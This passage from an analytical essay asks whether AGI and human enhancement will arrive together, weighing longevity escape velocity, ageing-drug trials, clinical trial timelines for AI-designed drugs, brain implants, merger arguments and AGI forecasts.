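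Suppose that medical progress lowers the risk of death at every age by a fixed percentage each year. For a person who is 65 today, the table shows the remaining life expectancy at later ages, calculated from the death rates in the year they reach each age.

| Age | No progress | Risk falls 1.5% a year | Risk falls 8.3% a year | Risk falls 16% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
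| 75 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
| 85 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 35.0 |
| 95 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 44.3 |

Rich countries have cut death rates by roughly 1.5 percent a year in good decades. If the rates fell by 8.3 percent a year, the risk of dying at each age would halve every eight years. This would exactly cancel the effect of growing older, so a person's remaining life expectancy would stay at 18.4 years. Escape velocity, strictly defined, means gaining a full extra year of life expectancy for every year of research, which at age 65 requires death rates to fall by about 11 percent a year.

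A single breakthrough would not be enough to extend life indefinitely. A drug that halved the risk of death at every age would add about 6 years to a 65-year-old's life expectancy. By 73, the patient's remaining life expectancy would have fallen back to 18.4 years, the same as before the drug, and regaining the lost years would take another drug just as good. Curing one disease does even less, because people saved from it soon die of something else. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer deaths would add only about three years to life expectancy at birth.

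### Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues looked for signs of such progress in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years, or less than three months per year, and the increase slowed over the period. They concluded that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing.

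In 2025, José Andrade and colleagues reached a similar result by studying life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year. Much of the earlier increase came from preventing deaths among infants and children, which are now so rare that preventing more would add little to life expectancy.

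Escape velocity depends on gains in life expectancy among older people, which have been smaller. The remaining life expectancy of Japanese women aged 65 rose from about 20.0 years in 1990 to 24.6 in 2019, or about two months per year. Life expectancy at birth for Japanese women was 87.45 years in 2019 and 87.13 in 2024, after the pandemic.

These trends do not rule out a breakthrough. All of the gains came from preventing and treating particular diseases, and a treatment that slowed ageing would lower the risk of most of them at once. Kurzweil could reasonably argue that the effects of such treatments cannot be predicted from figures that predate them. But then no trend supports his date for escape velocity, which depends entirely on treatments that have not yet been shown to work.

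### Trials of treatments for ageing

Several drugs slow ageing in mice. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system, lengthens the animals' lives even when treatment starts in late middle age. In 2025, researchers in Germany reported that combining rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib extended the lifespan of mice by about 30 percent.

Human trials have been small and their results modest. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, more than a hundred healthy people took rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug was fairly safe but did not reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle. Senolytics, drugs meant to clear old cells that no longer divide, did not slow bone breakdown in a 2024 trial with 60 older women. Neither trial was long or large enough to show an effect on lifespan.

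The best-known plan for a larger trial is TAME, which would give 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo and follow them for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age. Its organizers proposed it about a decade ago, but by the end of 2025 they had not raised enough money to start. Metformin is cheap and no longer under patent, so no company stands to profit from a good result.

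The most ambitious approach is partial reprogramming, which switches on a few genes in old cells to restore some features of young ones. In January 2026, American regulators allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, which mainly tests whether the treatment is safe in people with damaged optic nerves. Reprogramming a whole body would be much riskier, because cells reprogrammed too far lose their identity and can form tumours.

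Trials could be much shorter if a blood test could show within months whether a treatment had slowed ageing. Researchers have built many "ageing clocks", which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, and these estimates predict fairly well who will die sooner. But nobody has shown that a drug that lowers the estimated age also makes people live longer.

If Kurzweil is right about 2030, death rates among people over 65 who receive the new treatments should fall by at least 8 percent a year for several years in a row. Health-conscious people live longer anyway, so a test would have to compare the treated group with similar people randomly assigned to go without the treatments. With 10,000 people in each group, all aged 65 at the start, about 200 in the untreated group would die in the fifth year if nothing changed, compared with about 140 in the treated group.

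## Whether machine intelligence and human enhancement would arrive together

At their present rates of improvement, implants, genetic selection and anti-ageing drugs will not change people much by 2045. Anyone who expects machine intelligence and human enhancement to arrive together must therefore explain why enhancement would speed up when machine intelligence does. Supporters have offered four reasons: cheap computing drives both, AI will do the biological research, people with enhanced minds will build the AI, and people will have to merge with machines to keep up with them.

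### Cheap computing as a common cause

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil described overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he mainly meant AI). He expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to come around 2025, and AI to reach the human level in 2029. On this schedule, the tools for enhancing people would arrive shortly before human-level AI.

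Kurzweil called whether nanotechnology or human-level AI would come first a chicken-and-egg question. Human-level AI could solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems. Nanotechnology could supply the hardware for human-level AI, and nanorobots could scan brains so that programmers could copy how brains work. He thought nanotechnology would come first, by a few years.

As of late 2026, the order looks reversed, with AI ahead of nanotechnology. AI developers used silicon chips and didn't need brain scans, so they didn't have to wait for nanotechnology. Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by the end of 2025. Gene editing has produced its first approved treatment, for sickle cell disease, but this falls far short of the full effects Kurzweil expected by 2020.

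More computing power can also advance machine intelligence and human enhancement at very different speeds. AI developers can use it directly to improve models by training them for longer, while biologists who use it to analyse data still have to wait for results from cells, animals and patients. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) points out that drug research became less productive even though chemists' methods for making many candidate molecules at once improved 800-fold. The average time drugs spent in clinical trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 to 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018. The performance per dollar of graphics processors would have more than quadrupled between the midpoints of those periods if it had doubled at its usual rate.

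### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most careful case that AI would speed up progress in biology. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, because however intelligent it is, experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and human rules and physical laws still apply.

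His argument for fast progress in biology runs as follows:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries. A few researchers make most of them, and many could have come years earlier.
3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.
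4. Millions of AI biologists could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and biology would advance by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10.

Amodei expects the results to include a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years and probably better cognition for healthy people. He thinks mind uploading is possible in principle but unlikely within the ten years.

Amodei's main example for the second step is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Much of that delay came from a lack of data, which would have held back a cleverer biologist in 1990 too. Japanese researchers found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody recognized them as part of a bacterial immune system until about 2005, when databases held enough viral DNA for biologists to notice the matches. Missing data is one of Amodei's own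 limits, so the example supports a smaller speed-up than he infers from it.

A discovery also has to become a treatment. *Timelines of translational science* measured how long this takes, starting from the first research on a new technology. The median was 29 years until the first clinical trial and 36 until the first approved drug. If AI sped up the first 29 years of work tenfold but did not speed up the trials, the whole process would take about 10 years, making it three to four times as fast.

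Amodei answers that trials would get much shorter too. If a drug still took eight years to reach patients after its discovery, only discoveries from the first two years of a decade of AI biology would become approved treatments by the end of the decade.

### A drug with all the thinking removed

How much time AI could save depends on what people do during those years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020 spent an average of 2.3 years in Phase 1, which tests safety; 3.6 years in Phase 2, which looks for signs of a benefit; 3.3 years in Phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternatives in many patients; and 1.3 years with regulators. OpenAI's report puts the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, which leaves about three years for the work before the trials.

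The last column of the table assumes that all thinking is instantaneous. It also assumes that making the drug and testing it in animals would still take a year, that planning and analysis now take up a quarter of each trial phase, and that regulators would decide at once.

| Stage | Usual time in years | With instantaneous thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Research, design and animal tests | 3.0 | 1.0 |
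| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total | 13.5 | 7.9 |

The drug arrives 1.7 times as fast. If AGI designed it at the start of 2029, patients could have it in late 2036. A second drug that built on the first one's results would follow in late 2044. Kurzweil's schedule therefore leaves room for two generations of treatment before 2045, and each would have to multiply people's intelligence by a thousand to produce a million-fold increase.

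The quarter is a guess, and a generous one compared with the estimate in OpenAI's report that AI could cut clinical timelines by more than 20 percent. Other groups of drugs have similar timelines. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 7.9 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval for biological drugs from American start-ups.

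Implants are no faster. Almost three years after its first participant's surgery, Neuralink was still preparing its first pivotal trial.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The first AI-designed drugs have followed this pattern of fast design and ordinary trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI found the target and designed the molecule, and the developers had a candidate for testing after 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. In 2025 they published the results of an early Phase 2 trial with only 71 participants. Patients on the drug breathed better, and higher doses helped more, but the drug still needs larger trials.

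Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics, which designed the drug, announced a successful Phase 2 trial before selling it to Takeda for $4 billion in December 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. The drug then passed Phase 3 and met all 44 of the trials' ranked secondary goals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. American regulators should decide in early 2027, after more than four years of testing on a molecule whose design was already finished.

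AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that no AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026. It adds that even zasocitinib's status as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

AI may also be choosing better candidates. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from Phase 2, compared with 29 percent across the industry, though on limited data. About 7.9 percent of all drugs entering Phase 1 win approval. If AI raised only the Phase 2 rate, that share would rise to about 12 percent, and companies would need 8 candidates for each approval instead of 13. They would get more drugs for the same money, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

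All these drugs treat diseases, so they are indirect evidence about enhancement. That evidence may be too optimistic, because researchers know much better how to measure whether skin has cleared than whether a mind has improved.

### How much shorter trials could get

Some trials have been very fast. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years, but two Covid vaccines took only eight months. Adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, took 2.9 years. Amodei thinks about a year would be enough for most drugs that work very well. He thinks trials now take so long largely because the drugs are weak, and small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance.

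The statistics support him on this point. A trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2, about that of methylphenidate, takes 400 people per group. An implant that added 15 IQ points would have an effect of 1, so 16 people per group would be enough. Researchers could test the participants within days of the operation.

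Proving that the implant is safe would take far more people. If it seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 users for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm took five years to develop, enrolling more participants would not reveal it any sooner. Healthy volunteers have less reason than patients to accept this uncertainty.

The benefit of life extension is slow to appear. Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within Amodei's ten years, because a person who is 60 in 2035 will not turn 150 until 2125.

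Regulators can approve a drug based on a surrogate outcome, an early sign that usually accompanies the real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. Drugs given this accelerated approval in the United States finish clinical development about three years sooner. Amodei thinks a reliable ageing clock may be what life-extension research needs most. Researchers would have to validate the clock only once, by following treated people until enough of them had died, and could then use it in trials of later drugs.

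Companies could also run trials in parallel. A thousand teams could test a thousand drugs in the time it takes to test one, which improves the odds that at least one works. Parallel trials don't help when the design of the next drug depends on how the last one failed.

Computer simulations might replace some trials, though developers would need patient data to build the simulations and further trials to check them. An emulated brain would be the ideal test subject because researchers could test a thousand drugs on it overnight, but even optimistic forecasts put human emulation in the late 2040s.

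Looser rules would save less time than many people assume. The US Food and Drug Administration has already cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI's report. Some companies sell unapproved gene therapies in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras. This gets treatments to customers sooner but doesn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether they are safe.

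### Reaching millions of people

Copying widens the gap between machines and people. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies on the same computers and offer an improved version to all its users on the day it is ready.

Surgeons have to install implants one at a time. Suppose a surgical robot does 1,250 operations a year, or five a day for 250 days. Giving implants to 100 million people within ten years would take 8,000 robots. A determined industry could build that many, so surgery doesn't rule out mass enhancement. But if a new AI model appears every six months, 20 generations will come out in those ten years, and the first patients will have ten-year-old hardware in their heads. New software could help them up to a point, but then they would need another operation. A device that doctors could inject would avoid much of this, which is one reason Kurzweil prefers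 nanorobots.

Genetic selection is slower still. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 would be 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate around 2054. The child also can't consent to the selection, as an adult can to an implant.

Vinge's 1993 ideas for connecting brains to computers involved the same delay. He thought engineers might connect a computer to the optic nerve at about a million bits per second, but he called adding a fast channel beyond those the brain already has "vastly more intractable". He wondered whether a connection would work better if it were present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. Even if those experiments had succeeded, the first people with such a connection would have had to grow up with it.

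### Enhanced people as the builders of AI

Vinge thought human enhancement could produce superhuman intelligence before machines did. He described four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called improving people's own thinking "intelligence amplification" and thought it would very likely be easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind and engineers would only have to add to the result.

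Having several routes raises the chance of superhuman intelligence more than the chance that machine intelligence and human enhancement arrive together. If each of Vinge's routes had an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding by some date, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 26 percent chance that at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two did. Vinge noted that all but the biological route depend on better computer hardware. This shared dependence would make those routes succeed closer together in time, but better hardware has so far helped AI far more than it has helped interfaces.

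Human enhancement has also benefited less than he hoped from starting with a brain that evolution had already built, because engineers cannot easily change that brain. But they can alter any connection in an artificial neural network, test the result and undo the change within a day.

Vinge proposed letting people and computers play chess as teams. Garry Kasparov organized such a match in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters also had computers. For some years a good team beat any program playing alone, because people and programs were good at different things. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little.

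In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and similarly found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better.

Programmers who use AI to build AI are practising intelligence amplification in Vinge's broad sense. Their work probably brings AGI closer, but it does not change their own brains. If they succeeded, the gap between machine intelligence and human enhancement would widen unless some of them turned to biology.

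### Merging to keep up

Elon Musk has said for about ten years that people without a direct link to AI risk becoming its pets, and he founded Neuralink partly for this reason. In *The Merge*, a 2017 post, Sam Altman argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he guessed, people would get digital intelligence started and then fade into an evolutionary side branch. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster.

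Even if people need a merger, as this argument concludes, that doesn't determine when it will happen, though it does attract investment. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* cites a Financial Times report that Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. Investors can pay for more laboratories and volunteers, but they can't shorten a five-year follow-up to one year.

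Keeping up with AI is also harder than catching up with it. If AI doubles in ability every year and an implant gives its user a one-time tenfold increase in ability, the user will be as far behind as before after about three years and four months. To stay level for good, the added part of the person's mind has to improve as fast as AI does, so in practice it has to be the AI itself.

Altman writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the merge happens slowly". He suggests that by 2035 researchers might go from a materials breakthrough to a true high-bandwidth brain-computer interface within a year, and that some people would then choose to "plug in". He also writes that the takeoff towards superintelligence has already started. If he is right about both the slow merge and the takeoff, there will be years when superintelligent machines exist and almost nobody has merged with one, and the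 conflict he feared in 2017 could happen during those years.

His 2017 post avoids this problem by counting becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a form of merger. Hundreds of millions of people could then merge at once. But with the chatbot switched off, their own abilities would be the same as before, so they would not be enhanced under any definition that excludes phones.

### Enhanced or replaced

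If a linked machine does most of a person's thinking, it is unclear whether the person has been enhanced. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and does not expect that figure to change appreciably. If the machine expanded the person's total thinking a million-fold, the brain would contribute one millionth of it, or less than a tenth of a second of each day's thinking.

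Kurzweil replies that machine intelligence is human anyway, because human civilization produced it and partly modelled it on the brain. By that standard, a data centre with nobody connected to it is also human, so his reply applies equally to a merger and to a world in which machines have taken over.

A better test is to imagine connecting the same machine to someone else. A beginner relaying a chess program's moves would make the same moves as a grandmaster relaying them, so the program is the one playing. But if two mathematicians connected to identical machines would still discover different theorems, each is contributing something and can fairly be called "enhanced".

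Many cases would fall between these. The person might choose the questions and leave the machine to answer them, much as a company's owner relies on its engineers. That position is powerful, but it doesn't make the owner an engineer. It also doesn't seem to require an implant, since an owner can give instructions by speaking.

Chalmers has argued that a person could probably survive having each neuron gradually replaced by a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. Kurzweil's merger is different because nearly all the new parts do things the brain never did. Vinge had a similar worry about anyone who lives and grows indefinitely, and asked what fellow-feeling so great a mind could have with the one it started as.

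A brain link that replaces a person's thinking with a machine's answers could arrive much sooner than one that makes the person a better thinker, because it only has to deliver information. For enhancement, engineers would also have to know how to improve the brain's own reasoning, and nobody has yet done that in a healthy adult.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters use different definitions. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. A weakly general system must pass a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and be able to learn an old video game. A general system must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay its arrival.

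The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a stricter standard for AGI, which must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But the institute thinks the typical expert has been substantially underestimating AI's progress.

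Measured trends suggest earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, so at that rate it would reach about 2,000 hours, or one working year, after seven doublings, in the second half of 2028. This date is an extrapolation, not the group's own date for AGI, and a system that completed year-long tasks half the time could still fall short of the institute's definition. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that exponential progress is not certain to continue, but that if it does, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

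| Event | Forecast date | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2028 | Metaculus |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | Kurzweil |
| First general AI system | 2032 | Metaculus |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 to 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Longevity escape velocity, for diligent people | about 2030 | Kurzweil |
| Implants much faster than speech | a few years after 2026 | Musk |
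| High-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces | possibly by 2035 | Altman |
| Lifespan of 150, probably better cognition | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Amodei |
| Merger of people and machines | 2045 | Kurzweil |
| Human brain emulation | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |

The table's forecasts for AGI are more reliable than those for human enhancement. Most of the AGI forecasts come from large groups answering questions that specified what would count as AGI. The dates for cognitive enhancement come from Kurzweil and three heads of companies that would profit from it or from the AI behind it. None of the four says how large a gain would count or gives a probability for a date. The emulation forecasts are slightly better, since Sandberg's 2014 model gives a range of probabilities. Demographers publish careful forecasts of life expectancy, but they assume that no treatment slows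 ageing.

A forecasting panel could estimate when a randomized trial will first show that an implant or drug raises healthy adults' scores on a broad intelligence test by at least 15 points for a year. That estimate would be more useful than another AGI forecast for judging whether machine intelligence and human enhancement will arrive together.

Until such forecasts exist, the worked example is a rough substitute. If a cognitive enhancer takes about eight years to develop after AGI, it would arrive around 2040 if AGI came in 2032, and around 2058 if AGI came in 2050. Kurzweil's date of 2045 could therefore be roughly right for enhancement even if machines had by then been far ahead of people for more than a decade.

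### Four orders of arrival

Machine intelligence and human enhancement can arrive in four ways, and each has its supporters.

| Order | Who expects or favours it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines first | Good in 1965, Amodei | AI does most research unaided while trials of enhancement still enrol only patients |
| Enhancement first | Yudkowsky, as a policy | A lasting halt or plateau in AI, and a large gain in healthy people |
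| Together | Kurzweil, Altman | Devices that read single neurons across a living brain, in human trials before AGI |
| Neither this century | Modis comes closest | AI stops improving when computing power stops growing, and treatments for ageing fail |

Amodei belongs in the first row because he counts the years from the arrival of powerful AI. His shortest estimate, five years, could just about count as joint arrival, but his longest could not. The evidence as of late 2026 most clearly favours this row, because AI systems already speed up some of their developers' work, while no implant has improved a healthy person's mind.

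Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and has suggested that people use the time to make themselves intelligent enough to develop it safely. He doesn't predict that enhancement will come first. Good's fallback from 1962 was similar, except that he imagined a natural ceiling on machine intelligence instead of a ban. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but a halt that relied on genetic selection would have to last at least 25 years for the first selected children to grow up and do research.

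Support is hardest to find for a world with neither machine intelligence nor human enhancement. Modis thinks the pace of change has peaked, but he doesn't rule out AGI. Thorstad rejects an intelligence explosion but grants that machines may approach the human level. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel typically give a 20 percent chance that no system will be agreed to be AGI before 2100. Even then, researchers would have more than 70 years to find a way to enhance people through ordinary biology.

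Machine intelligence and human enhancement would arrive closer together if AI develops slowly. If AGI arrives around 2030, enhancement will have almost no time to catch up, and people will have to wait for whatever the machines can develop and test. If AGI takes until the 2050s, companies will have had decades to improve implants, and children selected as embryos in the 2020s will be old enough to work on both AI and enhancement. Joint arrival is therefore most plausible if AGI comes when the cautious experts expect it, about twenty years later than Kurzweil does.
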